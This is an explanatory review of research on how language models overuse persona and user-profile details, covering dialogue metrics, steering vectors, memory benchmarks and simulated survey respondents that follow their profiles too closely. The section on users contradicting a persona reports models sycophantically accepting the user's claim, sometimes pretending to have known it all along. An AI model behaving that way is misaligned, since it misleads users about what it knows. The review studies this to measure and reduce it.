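Most older measures of persona use are based on how consistent a reply is with the persona. One of them, C.Score, uses a classifier to compare the reply with each attribute. It adds 1 if the reply implies the attribute, subtracts 1 if the reply contradicts it, and adds nothing otherwise. Ruth scores 0 if she only sympathises about the train, and 5 if she works in all five of her attributes.

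In the PersonaChat experiment, the average C.Score, a consistency measure, rose on irrelevant utterances from 0.112 with no persona to 0.517 with one stray attribute and 0.919 with the full persona. A developer who chose among these three sets of replies by C.Score would have picked the one that overused the persona most. Scores on two other consistency measures, which look for persona words or similar words in the reply, increased in the same order.

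Comparing the replies with what a human wrote at the same point didn't help much either. ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, was 0.097 with no persona and 0.091 with the full persona. Any remark has many good replies, and most share few words with the one a crowdworker happened to write.

### Does a model treat the persona as a list of instructions?

Shin and colleagues suggest that models overuse personas because developers train them to satisfy every condition in a prompt. Models would then treat a persona sentence much like the instruction "answer in French". This explanation is plausible, but the comparison of inputs doesn't test it. The results show that the models fail to select the relevant persona details, and the results would look the same if that failure had another cause.

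All four models had received instruction training, so there was no base model for comparison. A direct test would give the same inputs to a base model and its later versions and check whether overuse appears with the training. The closest evidence is from Zhou and colleagues, who found that further training increased persona effects in most of their model pairs. But they measured choices between two options, and a persona can influence a model's choice without the model mentioning it.

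Some of the overuse may also have been a response to the wording of the test prompt. The PersonaChat prompt included an instruction to maintain the persona and permission to refer to its attributes. The MBTI-S2Conv prompt contained no such invitation, and overuse on irrelevant utterances was lower there. However, the two datasets differ in so many other ways that this comparison can't show whether the wording caused the difference.

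Overuse could also arise without any instruction training. Writers seldom give a character five specific traits and then never use them, so a model trained on ordinary text could learn that details at the top of a document usually matter later. The PersonaChat crowdworkers who talked too much about their assigned personas had the same habit of using the details they were given. If this explanation is right, a base model would overuse its persona too.

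### Overusing facts about the user

Assistants that remember their users have a similar problem. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,700 test questions built around the long conversation histories of 20 users. One user who often talks about cooking and kitchen tools asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, two protocols for loading web pages, and a good answer would not mention cooking.

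The study tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, with four systems for storing and retrieving memories. Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%. That score also covers excessive agreement with the user and repetitive answers, but the drop was just as clear on questions unrelated to the user. GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 on these questions without memory, 77.6 with simple retrieval and 38.0 with a system that summarises information about the user.

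Hu and colleagues then measured attention and found that, after adjusting for length, tokens from the memories received on average more than twice as much as tokens from the user's question. The memory systems also retrieved entries when none were relevant, so the models had plenty of irrelevant text to attend to.

This fits the idea that models give personal details priority, but it is weak evidence that the attention causes the unwanted mentions. Attention shows where a model takes information from, and some of that information has no effect on the answer. A stronger test would reduce the attention to the memories and check whether the unwanted mentions disappeared. The memories were also facts about the user, and nobody has shown that the twofold ratio holds for a speaker's persona such as Ruth's.

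Research on user profiles shows that newer models can still bring up irrelevant personal details. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a profile of the user and asked questions that did not require it. A language model then scored the answers for irrelevant personal detail, with 100 meaning none.

| Model | No profile | With profile |
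|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 86.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100 | 46.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4 | 10.7 |

More capable models didn't reliably do better. The largest Qwen3 model did better than the smallest, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did far worse than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. The differences between companies suggest that how each developer trains its models matters a great deal, although the study did not examine training.

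### Subtracting the tendency

If the tendency to use every detail has a recognisable form in a model's activations, it should be possible to remove it there. Shin and colleagues did this with a steering vector, in a method they call SCONPOS. For each dialogue in a training set, they prepared two prompts, one with the whole persona (All) and one with only the relevant attributes (Match). They ran the model on both prompts without letting it write a reply, and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt in one chosen layer. Call these *α* for the full persona and *m* for the matching one. The steering vector *o* is the average difference over *N* dialogues:

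$$o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\alpha_i - m_i)$$

When the model later answers with the full persona in its prompt, the method subtracts a multiple of this vector at the same layer:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \alpha - \lambda\, o$$

The number λ sets the strength. Layers in roughly the middle third of the model worked best, and very large values of λ disrupted the text.

The researchers compared this with several ways of prompting the model to be more careful, and with an established steering method that computes its vector from complete replies. For Llama 3.1 on PersonaChat, the overuse scores were:

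| Method | Overuse |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.917 |
| Writing a reply and then revising it | 0.913 |
| Breaking the task into parts | 0.899 |
| Reasoning step by step | 0.867 |
| Steering vector from replies | 0.830 |
| Steering vector from prompts | 0.743 |

The vector from prompts also reduced overuse in Qwen2.5, from 0.880 to 0.718, and in DeepSeek's model, from 0.777 to 0.496. Three annotators compared 50 pairs of PersonaChat replies, and the majority judged the steered reply more appropriate to the persona in 76% of pairs and more coherent in 68%.

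One example shows why reasoning helped so little. The other speaker asked about knitting, the persona's favourite hobby. With the plain prompt, Llama 3.1 mentioned an unrelated tattoo in its answer. With step-by-step reasoning, it mentioned shopping, which had carried over from the reasoning. When the researchers applied the steering vector, the reasoning stayed on knitting.

These experiments support part of the researchers' explanation. The vector comes from a moment before the model starts writing, so some of the tendency must already be present when it finishes reading the prompt. Adding the vector instead of subtracting it made overuse worse. To test whether the vector captured only the full persona's greater length, the researchers repeated the relevant attributes in the shorter prompt until the two were about equally long. Averaged over the three models, subtracting the original vector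 reduced overuse on relevant utterances from 0.821 to 0.649, and subtracting the length-matched version reduced it to 0.628.

A vector from one dataset also worked on the other, though less well. On PersonaChat, the vector from MBTI-S2Conv lowered Llama 3.1's score from 0.917 to 0.811. The models therefore seem to have a fairly general internal signal for irrelevant persona content, but these tests don't show that instruction training produced it.

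The method requires access to the model's activations, which most users of commercial models such as GPT-4.1 don't have. It needs little data, since 5% of the training dialogues gave most of the benefit. Steering three middle layers instead of one lowered average overuse on PersonaChat further, from 0.652 to 0.591, but the replies scored worse on a measure that also counts underuse.

Prompting worked much better in the study of user profiles. Wang and colleagues asked models to decide, before answering, whether the profile and stored memories were really necessary. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 15.6 to 91.0 on the 100-point scale, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 21.5 to 81.0. These models are more capable than the ones Shin and colleagues tried to repair, and the instruction addressed the problem directly, unlike a general request to think step by step. The task was also easier, because the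 right decision was always to leave the profile out, whereas Ruth has to mention her garden when someone asks about it.

A detail can also keep shaping a model's answers after the model stops mentioning it. Wang and colleagues gave models open requests for advice and measured what share of the suggestions useful to the person appeared in the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro included 71.3% of them when it had no personal information and 22.1% when it had a profile and memories. When the model first considered whether it needed the information, the share rose to only 36.3%. Filtering the text for unwanted mentions would not detect this influence.

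### Measuring both faults at once

A score that only goes down when a reply uses fewer attributes would favour a model that ignores its persona completely. Shin and colleagues therefore propose the Persona Appropriateness Score (PAS), which compares the topics of the other speaker's utterance with those of the reply. Each text becomes a distribution over the persona's topics, plus one extra category for text that touches none of them. Write *U* for the utterance's distribution, *R* for the reply's and *M* for the average of the two. The score is:

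$$\text{PAS} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{D(U\,\|\,M) + D(R\,\|\,M)}{2}}$$

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. With base-2 logarithms, the score ranges from 0 (no shared topics) to 1 (a perfect match).

Suppose someone asks Ruth only about her vegetables. If she talks only about them, the score is 1. If she divides her reply equally between vegetables and church, *M* gives vegetables 0.75 and church 0.25. The two divergences are 0.415 and 0.208, and the score is 0.44. If she covers all five attributes equally, the score falls to 0.22. If she mentions none of them, the score is 0, so underuse also lowers it.

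The overall score, PAS, is the harmonic mean of the averages for relevant and irrelevant utterances, so it stays low unless both are high. A model that never used its persona would score perfectly on irrelevant utterances but very poorly on relevant ones, and its PAS would be close to 0. For Llama 3.1 on PersonaChat, the steering vector raised PAS from 0.049 to 0.301. Even with the vector, replies often didn't match the topic well.

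PAS behaves as intended, but it tracks human opinion poorly. Ten volunteers rated the appropriateness of 500 replies, and the correlation between PAS and their ratings was 0.093. That correlation is statistically significant, but PAS accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ratings. None of the other measures correlated significantly with the ratings.

Each reply had only one rating, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the raters agreed. They repeated the test with 100 replies, each rated by three online workers. The correlation was 0.155, which could easily have arisen by chance in so small a sample. The workers also agreed with each other only slightly more than they would have by chance, which limits how closely any score could match their judgement.

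In the repeat, the older overuse score had a correlation of −0.197 with the ratings. The correlation should be negative, because more overuse should make a reply less appropriate, so the older score did at least as well as the new one. The clearest result came from one of the consistency measures. Replies with more words similar to the persona's received lower ratings, with a correlation of −0.235, when the measure should have had a positive correlation.

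PAS also assumes that a good reply stays on the topic of the last utterance. But people often change the subject, and someone who never talks about herself unless asked is dull to talk to. If Ruth responds to the story about the train by mentioning that she missed the start of a shift last week, that may be her most natural reply. Topic labels can't distinguish it from a clumsy reference to nursing, which may be another reason the score matches readers' judgments so weakly.

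### Strengthening the attributes that fit

Instead of suppressing irrelevant attributes, a method can strengthen the relevant ones. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Persona Following at Decoding Time via Dynamic Importance Estimation*, start from the psychological finding that different situations bring out different parts of a personality. Their method, Persona Dynamic Decoding, first lets the model write an ordinary reply *G* to the full prompt *T*. It then deletes each attribute in turn and measures how much less probable that same reply becomes. The importance of attribute *i* is:

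$$I_i = \log \frac{p(G \mid T)}{p(G \mid T \text{ without attribute } i)}$$

Suppose Ruth's first reply is about tomatoes. If deleting the sentence about vegetables makes the reply 20 times less probable, that sentence has an importance of log 20, or about 3. If deleting the churchgoing sentence doesn't change the reply's probability, that sentence has an importance of 0. The model then writes the reply again, and at each step the method favours tokens that the two most important attributes make more probable.

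Liu and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with characters from fiction and other role-playing scenarios. With GPT-4o as judge, the new replies beat those from an ordinary persona prompt in 39% to 49% of comparisons and lost in 31% to 39%, with the rest tied. Two attributes were a practical compromise. Using more improved the replies at first, but beyond a certain number the extra attributes were irrelevant to the scene and made the replies worse.

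That is a modest improvement, and the study didn't measure overuse. The method may not reduce overuse, because it rates each attribute's importance using the model's own first reply. If that reply mentions Ruth's church unnecessarily, deleting the churchgoing sentence will make the reply much less probable, so the method will rate churchgoing as important and encourage the model to say more about it. Liu and colleagues found that the importance rankings held up fairly well when the first reply was of lower quality, but a poor reply doesn't necessarily overuse the persona. Testing the method on the irrelevant utterances from Shin and colleagues' study would show whether it reduces overuse.

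### When the other speaker contradicts the persona

So far the persona has been correct, and the model has only had to decide when to mention it. *I Know, but I Don't Know!* (Koo, Kim and Lim, 2026) examines what happens when the conversation contradicts the persona. The system prompts in this study describe the user. In one case, the prompt says the user likes playing with dolls, and the user then says that they don't like it at all.

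They sorted replies into three types. An adhering reply keeps to the prompt, for example by saying that it thought the user liked dolls. A sycophantic reply accepts the new statement without question, and may even claim to have known it all along. A wavering reply avoids the issue or mixes up the two versions. The study's main score combines the first two types, but the underlying shares are easy to recover:

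| Model | Kept to the prompt | Went along with the user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 17% | 82% |
| Mistral-7B | 34% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 52% | 48% |

These figures are for a single message with no earlier conversation. Wavering was rare, at about 1% or less. When there was an earlier conversation, scores depended heavily on where the contradiction appeared. The study's scale runs from 0 (always going along with the user) to 1 (always keeping to the prompt). Where the models had otherwise used the relevant attribute correctly, they scored 0.68 to 0.81 if only the earlier conversation contradicted the persona, 0.21 to 0.60 if only the latest message did, and 0.11 to 0.43 if both did.

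All four models also kept to the prompt more often when the user phrased the contradiction as a question, like "You know I don't like playing with dolls, right?"

Keeping to the prompt may not be the right response. Users are a better source on their own tastes than a stored description, and they may have changed their minds. It would often be natural to ask about the discrepancy, but the test instructions ruled out replying with questions. The standard is clearer for a model's own persona. A model playing Ruth, for example, should correct a stranger who tells her she has never been to church.

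The results still fit poorly with the idea that models treat every persona sentence as an instruction, because a model that did so should defend those sentences when someone denies them. Llama 3.1 8B had one of the highest overuse scores in Shin and colleagues' tests, yet it gave up the stated attribute about half the time when the user denied it in Koo and colleagues' tests. The two studies concern different people's personas, so the comparison is loose, but a model may readily mention a detail without maintaining it when challenged. In a conversation with Ruth, it could bring up her church unprompted and then drop it as soon as somebody objected.

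## Why simulated people follow their profile more closely than real people do

When a model answers a survey question by choosing an option, it can't mention Ruth's church or her vegetables, but her profile can still influence its choice too much. To show this, a researcher has to know how much the same facts influence real people's choices. An early account of the problem, from 2023, didn't include that comparison and dealt with free text.

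### Caricature

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, call a simulated person a caricature if its replies show both individuation and exaggeration. Individuation means that the replies differ recognisably from those the model writes without the persona. Exaggeration means that they contain too much of what is typical of the persona and too little about the topic. Individuation is not a fault by itself, because groups of people do differ in their opinions.

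The researchers tested GPT-4, then the leading model, with 15 single-label personas, such as "conservative" or "80-year-old". They generated 100 replies for each persona on each topic. For comparison, they generated replies on the topic from an unspecified "person", and replies from the persona with no topic. They then used a classifier to distinguish the persona's replies from the unspecified person's, and its accuracy was the individuation score.

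To measure exaggeration, they drew an axis through a numerical map of word meanings, running from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona. If *c* is the average position of a set of replies along this axis, the score is:

$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{c(\text{persona and topic}) - c(\text{topic only})}{c(\text{persona only}) - c(\text{topic only})}$$

Suppose an unspecified person's replies about gardening are at 0.1, and a churchgoer's replies on no particular topic are at 0.5. If the churchgoer's replies about gardening are at 0.3, they are halfway between those values and score 0.5. A score of 1 would mean the topic made no difference.

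In simulated interviews, the classifier was more than 95% accurate for every persona. In a simulated online forum, exaggeration was highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas. For example, GPT-4's nonbinary persona wrote about identity when the topic was computers and electronics. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, perhaps because they give the model little to write about, so it relies more on the persona. Similarly, the models in *PANDA* overused their personas more when the earlier conversation was missing.

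A low score doesn't rule out stereotypes. The "woman" persona scored low, yet when GPT-4 was given no topic, it had her praise her new vacuum cleaner. The score also compares GPT-4 only with itself. Real churchgoers may mention church more often than other people when they write about gardening, and the method doesn't show how much would be normal.

Caricature can also affect groups of simulated people. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) put such personas into simulated social networks and found that polarisation came mainly from the personas' instructions, rather than from their demographic labels alone.

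### Simulated people and their real counterparts

*Answering the persona, not the person*, a November 2026 study by Konrad Suchecki and Laurent Florès, provides the missing comparison. They described 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, in persona prompts with 31 attributes each: the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances (such as age, education, health and how well they managed on their income) and 21 personal values. Each value came with the person's own rating, as in "Caring for nature and the environment: Like me". No model wrote or embellished any part of the descriptions.

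Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, two low-cost models from 2025, then answered 15 of the survey's attitude questions as each person. Every question went to the model in a separate call, so it couldn't see its earlier answers. The real person had already answered the same questions. (Florès founded a company that offers simulated survey samples, which gives him no obvious reason to exaggerate their faults.)

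Suchecki and Florès measured the persona's influence with regression, which predicts an answer by adding up a contribution from each attribute. They fitted the regression on four fifths of the people, used it to predict the answers of the remaining fifth, and repeated this until everyone had a prediction. They did this separately for the human answers and for each model's answers. The resulting R² is the share of the variance in the answers (how widely they spread) that the persona predicts.

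R² can mislead if a model gives almost everyone the same answer. The persona might predict the few remaining differences perfectly and still matter very little. The study's main measure is therefore absolute explained variance (AEV), which puts the predicted variation on a human scale:

$$\text{AEV} = R^2 \times \frac{\text{variance of the simulated answers}}{\text{variance of the human answers}}$$

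For worry about climate change, the persona predicted 76.2% of the variance in GPT-5-mini's answers, but those answers had only 47.5% as much variance as the human ones. The AEV is 0.762 × 0.475, or 0.362. For the real respondents, the variance ratio is 1, so the AEV is simply their R², which was 0.167. These are the averages over all 15 questions:

| | Real respondents | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
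|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance the persona predicts (R²) | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |
| Total variance, on the human scale | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Absolute explained variance | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance the persona does not predict, on the human scale | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Effective dimensions across the 15 questions | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |

The persona therefore accounted for 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in the real people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. The study calls this over-determination.

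Following the profile too closely is a different fault from giving answers that are too uniform, although the two often occur together. On average, the most common option made up about 46% of each model's answers to a question, compared with 30% of the human answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports similar narrowing in four other datasets, where models effectively used fewer response options than people did on 75% to 99% of the items. But both models' answers varied more than the human ones on the question of whether children should learn obedience. The AEV was 1.22 for each model, so the persona alone produced more variation than the total among real respondents.

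Interest in politics was the clearest exception. GPT-5-mini described 89% of its simulated people as "quite interested", while 33% of real people gave that answer. Its AEV was 0.054, compared with 0.208 for real people. A persona can therefore have too little influence on one question and too much on another.

The last row of the table shows how closely answers to different questions go together. It comes from the correlations between every pair of questions, through a formula called the participation ratio, in which λ₁ to λ₁₅ are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations:

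$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

For two questions whose answers have a correlation of *r*, the formula reduces to 2/(1 + *r*²). It gives 2 if the answers are unrelated, 1.6 if *r* is 0.5, and 1 if each answer fully determines the other. Fifteen unrelated questions would give 15. The lower figures for the models mean that a few of a simulated person's answers predict the rest better than a real person's would. The model was not shown its earlier answers, so the correlations can't come from matching them. They must come from the persona and the way the model uses it.

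### Close to the typical answer

A faithful simulation would answer like someone drawn at random from all the people who fit the profile. Suchecki and Florès argue that the model behaves more like a judge estimating what such a person would typically say, and that estimate would be the same for everyone who fits the profile.

They tested this by using the regression fitted to human answers to calculate a typical answer for each profile. The real respondents' answers had an average correlation of 0.44 with the typical answers, compared with 0.59 for Gemini's and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini's, so the simulated people were more typical than the real ones. The two models' answers had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the actual person behind the profile. The regression reached 0.44 with the same attributes, so the models followed the profile very closely but did not use all the information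 in it.

If a model's answers were related to a person's only through the typical answer, the correlation between them would be roughly the model's correlation with the typical answer times the person's. This product is 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26 for Gemini and 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.24 for GPT-5-mini. The observed correlations are barely higher, so the models apparently inferred little about the individual beyond the typical answer.

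However, the models' answers rose and fell with the typical answer but were not always close to it. On an average question, the mean simulated answer was about half a human standard deviation from the mean human answer. Both models portrayed people as more interested in politics, more supportive of redistribution and less religious than they really were. Before correcting for these shifts, Gemini's answers were slightly further from the typical answer than real people's (an average squared distance of 0.829 compared with 0.808), and GPT-5-mini's were only slightly closer, at 0.773. Once the researchers subtracted the average shift for each question, the distances fell to 0.587 for Gemini and 0.434 for GPT-5-mini.

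A shift that affects simulated people in general is more likely to come from the model than from their descriptions. Suchecki and Florès note that the shift fits earlier evidence that models favour socially desirable answers, but their experiment couldn't identify the cause.

### Why asking again does not help

Running each persona several times recovers little of the missing variety. Suchecki and Florès had GPT-5-mini answer all 15 questions three times for each of 1,000 personas. Any two answers from the same persona to the same question were identical 70.5% of the time. The variance between runs was 0.098 on the human scale, about 12% of the variance of real people's answers around what their profiles predict (0.808).

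More randomness would make the simulated answers more varied, but not in the way real people's answers vary. A real person who trusts others more than her profile suggests will probably still do so next month, and she may also be more likely than her profile suggests to think people are helpful. Random differences between runs don't persist like this, and they aren't connected to the answers to other questions. Averaging many runs removes them and leaves a more precise estimate of the model's usual answer for that profile.

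Suchecki and Florès suggest that future systems first estimate the typical answer, then add individual deviations that match those in human data in size, stability and links between questions.

### The attribute closest in meaning

The next step was to find which attributes contributed most to the prediction. Attributes overlap (older people are more likely to be retired, for example), so an attribute's measured contribution depends on which others are already in the formula. Shapley decomposition deals with this by adding the attributes in many orders, recording how much each one improves the prediction when added, and averaging the results.

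In the human data, the three kinds of attribute mattered about equally. In the models, values mattered most. These are the average contributions to the AEV:

| Part of the persona | Real respondents | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.037 |
| Nine facts about circumstances | 0.059 | 0.221 | 0.081 |
| 21 personal values | 0.072 | 0.310 | 0.351 |

In GPT-5-mini, the values account for nearly all of the excess over real people. The other two rows add up to 0.118, close to the human 0.119. In Gemini, circumstances also have far more influence than they should.

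The influential value changed with the question, and it was usually the one closest to it in meaning. Suchecki and Florès call this semantic anchoring. The table shows how much of the predictable part of the answers came from the closest value:

| Question | Closest value | Real respondents | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about climate change | Caring for nature | 47.5% | 47.6% | 69.8% |
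| Personal responsibility for reducing climate change | Caring for nature | 24.9% | 53.5% | 62.4% |
| Government should reduce income differences | Equal treatment | 14.1% | 47.6% | 67.0% |
| Children should learn obedience | Following rules | 10.4% | 39.1% | 67.3% |

In the first row, Gemini's share is the same as the human share, but Gemini's total is larger, so caring for nature contributes 0.138 to Gemini's AEV and 0.079 to the human AEV.

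Sometimes an attribute's similarity in meaning to the question is misleading. Country is the best predictor of whether real people say that others mostly try to be helpful, accounting for 55% of the predictable part of their answers. GPT-5-mini relied most on whether the persona valued helping others, even though the question is about how other people behave rather than how the person wants to behave.

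The models' answers depended on at least as many attributes as real people's answers did. If all the influential attributes counted equally, the predictable part of the answers would correspond to about six attributes for real people, eight for Gemini and seven for GPT-5-mini. The models differed from people in which attributes influenced the answers and how strongly.

*When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that predictions were better when the attributes in a prompt were chosen for their correlation with the answer in human data than when they were chosen for being closest in meaning to the question. This suggests that models use some real statistical relationships between attributes and answers. It also suggests that the attribute most obviously related to a question is not necessarily the most useful one to include.

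Country had much more influence in the other simulation of the European Social Survey. Naming it there made the simulated country averages track the real ones far better. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, used Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with profiles that contained no list of values. Without that list, the models may have relied more on country, although the models and the measure were also different.

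### Withholding the strongest attributes

A decomposition shows that an attribute is associated with the answers, but not that removing it would change them. Suchecki and Florès therefore ran a masking experiment with GPT-5-mini and 1,000 of the personas. For each question, they withheld the three attributes that had contributed most. In one version they deleted the attributes' lines, and in the other they kept the lines but replaced the person's answers with "Not recorded". They also reran the complete personas for comparison.

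With the complete personas, the AEV was 0.427. It fell to 0.230 when the lines were missing and to 0.219 when they read "Not recorded". These results are too close for the shorter prompt to be the main reason for the fall. About 53% of answers changed, compared with 29.5% between identical runs. Even so, the 28 weaker attributes explained more of GPT-5-mini's variation than all 31 did for real people, whose AEV was 0.192 in the main sample.

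The model also relied more on the remaining 28 attributes after the deletion. By themselves, they predicted 0.184 of the variation with the complete persona in the prompt and 0.230 without the other three attributes. This increase made up for about a fifth of what those three had contributed. In an earlier version of the experiment, which removed only the strongest attribute, the second strongest took its place in 13 of the 15 questions.

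What happened after three deletions depended on the question:

| Question | Attributes withheld | Strongest attribute afterwards | AEV compared with the complete persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about climate change | Caring for nature, understanding different people, equal treatment | Helping and caring for others | 46% |
| Satisfaction with life | Feeling about income, health, main activity | Freedom to make own decisions | 10% |
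| Allowing immigrants of a different ethnic group | Equal treatment, understanding different people, country | Trying new and different things | 126% |
| Interest in politics | Equal treatment, strong government, freedom to make own decisions | Years of education | 157% |

For satisfaction with life, GPT-5-mini mostly gave one answer, with the most common option rising from 42% to 71% of the total. For immigration, its answers varied even more than before, apparently because it used another basis for distinguishing between people. The large percentage for political interest reflects a small absolute change, as the AEV only rose from 0.028 to 0.045.

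Suchecki and Florès emphasize that the model showed no sign of doubt when information was missing. Averaged over all the questions, the most common option rose from 45% to 55% of answers after the deletion, so the answers became more alike. But the prompt asked for exactly one of the listed options with no explanation, and the options in the published example don't include "don't know". The model therefore had almost no way to express doubt, even if its probabilities had become less certain.

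### Other explanations

Real people misread questions, change their minds and answer carelessly. No persona could predict that noise, so it lowers the human R². To correct for this, Suchecki and Florès divided R² by the reliability of the answers, which is the share of their variance that isn't noise. They had no repeated human answers to measure reliability from, so they tried a range of values. A reliability of 0.7 raises the human R² from 0.192 to 0.274, while GPT-5-mini's corrected figure is 0.88. The gap would disappear on a typical question only if human reliability were about 0.22, which would mean that more than three quarters of the variance was noise. A more flexible prediction method raised the human R² only to 0.208.

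Prompt order is harder to rule out as an explanation. The 21 values always came last, immediately before the question, which may have given them extra weight. Suchecki and Florès list this as a limitation and did not test other orders. But position can't explain everything, because "equal treatment" dominates the answers about income differences even though 18 other values come between it and the question. A different order might reduce the influence of the values as a whole, but the relevant one would probably still have more influence than the others.

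The two models also ran at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among likely answers. Gemini's was 0, so it always chose the most probable option, whereas GPT-5-mini's was fixed at 1. The authors reply that more randomness should have given GPT-5-mini more variance and a lower R², and that the opposite happened. This is a good answer to the claim that temperature explains the difference between the models, but it doesn't show how much of Gemini's over-determination comes from its temperature setting. At temperature 0, a model that gives "yes" only a slightly higher probability than "no" will answer "yes" every time. GPT-5-mini's results are therefore better evidence that over-determination doesn't depend on removing randomness.

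Other studies also find that models' answers follow a persona's profile more closely than real people's do. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B on questions from the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. They measured how much of the variation in answers a single demographic attribute explains. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60% to 69% in the models. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for models. More capable models did no better, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the effect of attributes more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

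One prompt told the model to answer "based only on this profile", which is practically an instruction to follow the profile more closely than a real person would. A second prompt omitted this phrase and asked for the probability of each option. With that prompt, the median effect was still positive for every model, although the smallest model often failed to give a valid answer in that format.

*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. Simulated people's answers were more tightly linked to one another than real people's. Controlling for demographics also weakened the links far more among simulated people, which suggests that demographics accounted for more of them. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports,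 in its review of related research, that simulated philosophers in another study had the same problem.

In contrast, *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) replaced the entire demographic identity in a prompt and found that the model's answers moved by less than 2% of their error, so demographic facts can have very little effect on some models and questions. This result is easier to reconcile with GPT-5-mini's results than with those of Chen and colleagues, because country and circumstances had about the right amount of influence on GPT-5-mini, and the excess influence came from the values. Political views, which produced the most extreme figures in Chen and colleagues' study, are also closer to values than to facts such as age. Over-determination may be strongest when the profile contains something that looks like an opinion, but no study here tested that directly.

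None of this identifies what happens inside the models. Masking shows that GPT-5-mini's answers depend on certain lines of the prompt, but Suchecki and Florès say they have not found an internal rule. Activation patching could test whether the model carries "caring for nature" forward to the answer about climate change, but it requires access that the providers of these two models don't offer. Suchecki and Florès also propose comparing base models with their later versions to see whether training contributes to the problem. They cite a 2026 study of a US opinion panel in which base models better reproduced the spread of human answers and the demographic patterns.

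### Good averages, poor individuals

A typical answer can be useful for describing a group but nearly useless for predicting what an individual will say. Suppose people who fit Ruth's description give an average of 6 when asked how far most people can be trusted, on a scale from 0 to 10, and most of them answer between 3 and 9 (these figures are invented). A model that answers 6 every time gets the average right. It is wrong about most of the individuals, but their differences from 6 cancel out in the average.

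Giving the typical answer distorts results more when a question has few options, because the answer has to be one of them. Suppose that 55% of churchgoers and 45% of other people oppose assisted dying. A model that always gives each group's majority answer will have every churchgoer oppose it and everyone else support it. The model gets the direction of the difference right but inflates it from 10 percentage points to 100.

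When Chen and colleagues asked four models for probabilities, three came close to the overall distribution of answers in both the US survey and the World Values Survey. They also compared the models' predictions for individuals with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. The table was right 58.9% of the time in the US survey, and no model beat it. In the World Values Survey, the table was right 38.8% of the time, compared with 17% to 25% for the models when they gave a single answer. Studies of digital twins, described in the next section, also report weak matches with individuals.

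Even the averages of simulated responses need checking against human data. Suchecki and Florès recommend simulated respondents for early exploration and for comparing broad groups, but a shift of half a standard deviation in the average is enough to make an estimate of public opinion badly wrong. Wang found that averaging the survey results of neighbouring countries estimated a country's attitudes better than any of the simulations.

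Simulated answers can also misrepresent the differences between groups. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's single answers, the typical gap between demographic groups was 2.3 times the real one in the US survey and 2.5 times in the World Values Survey. The wrong group had the most extreme opinion in 50% and 72% of comparisons, respectively. On whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points, while simulated ones differed by 74.

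## What models say on topics the persona does not mention

A persona prompt covers only a small part of what a user might ask about. Ruth's prompt doesn't mention assisted dying, ghosts or seats on a train, yet a model playing her will answer questions on all three. It can reach an answer in four ways. It can infer her view from a stated attribute that correlates with it, giving the attribute about as much weight as it has among real people. It can apply a stereotype, which gives a group label too much weight or ties it to the wrong view. It can drop the persona and answer as its default character. Or it can invent a detail, such as a mother who died in a hospice, and base the answer on that.

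### What would tell them apart

Suppose, as before, that 55% of people who fit Ruth's description oppose assisted dying. Suppose also that only 20% of otherwise similar people who never go to church oppose it, and that the model answers "no" in 10% of runs when it has no persona (all these figures are invented). A researcher could then change the churchgoing line and compare the results:

| How the model answers | "No" when Ruth goes every Sunday | "No" when Ruth never goes |
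|---|---|---|
| Inference at the right strength | 55% | 20% |
| Stereotype | 95% | 5% |
| Default character | 10% | 10% |

The result for the churchgoing Ruth isn't enough by itself. A model that applied the stereotype in half its runs and used its default character in the other half would answer "no" about 53% of the time, almost the same as real people. The researcher would see the difference only after changing the line in the prompt, when the model's share of "no" answers would fall to about 8% instead of 20%.

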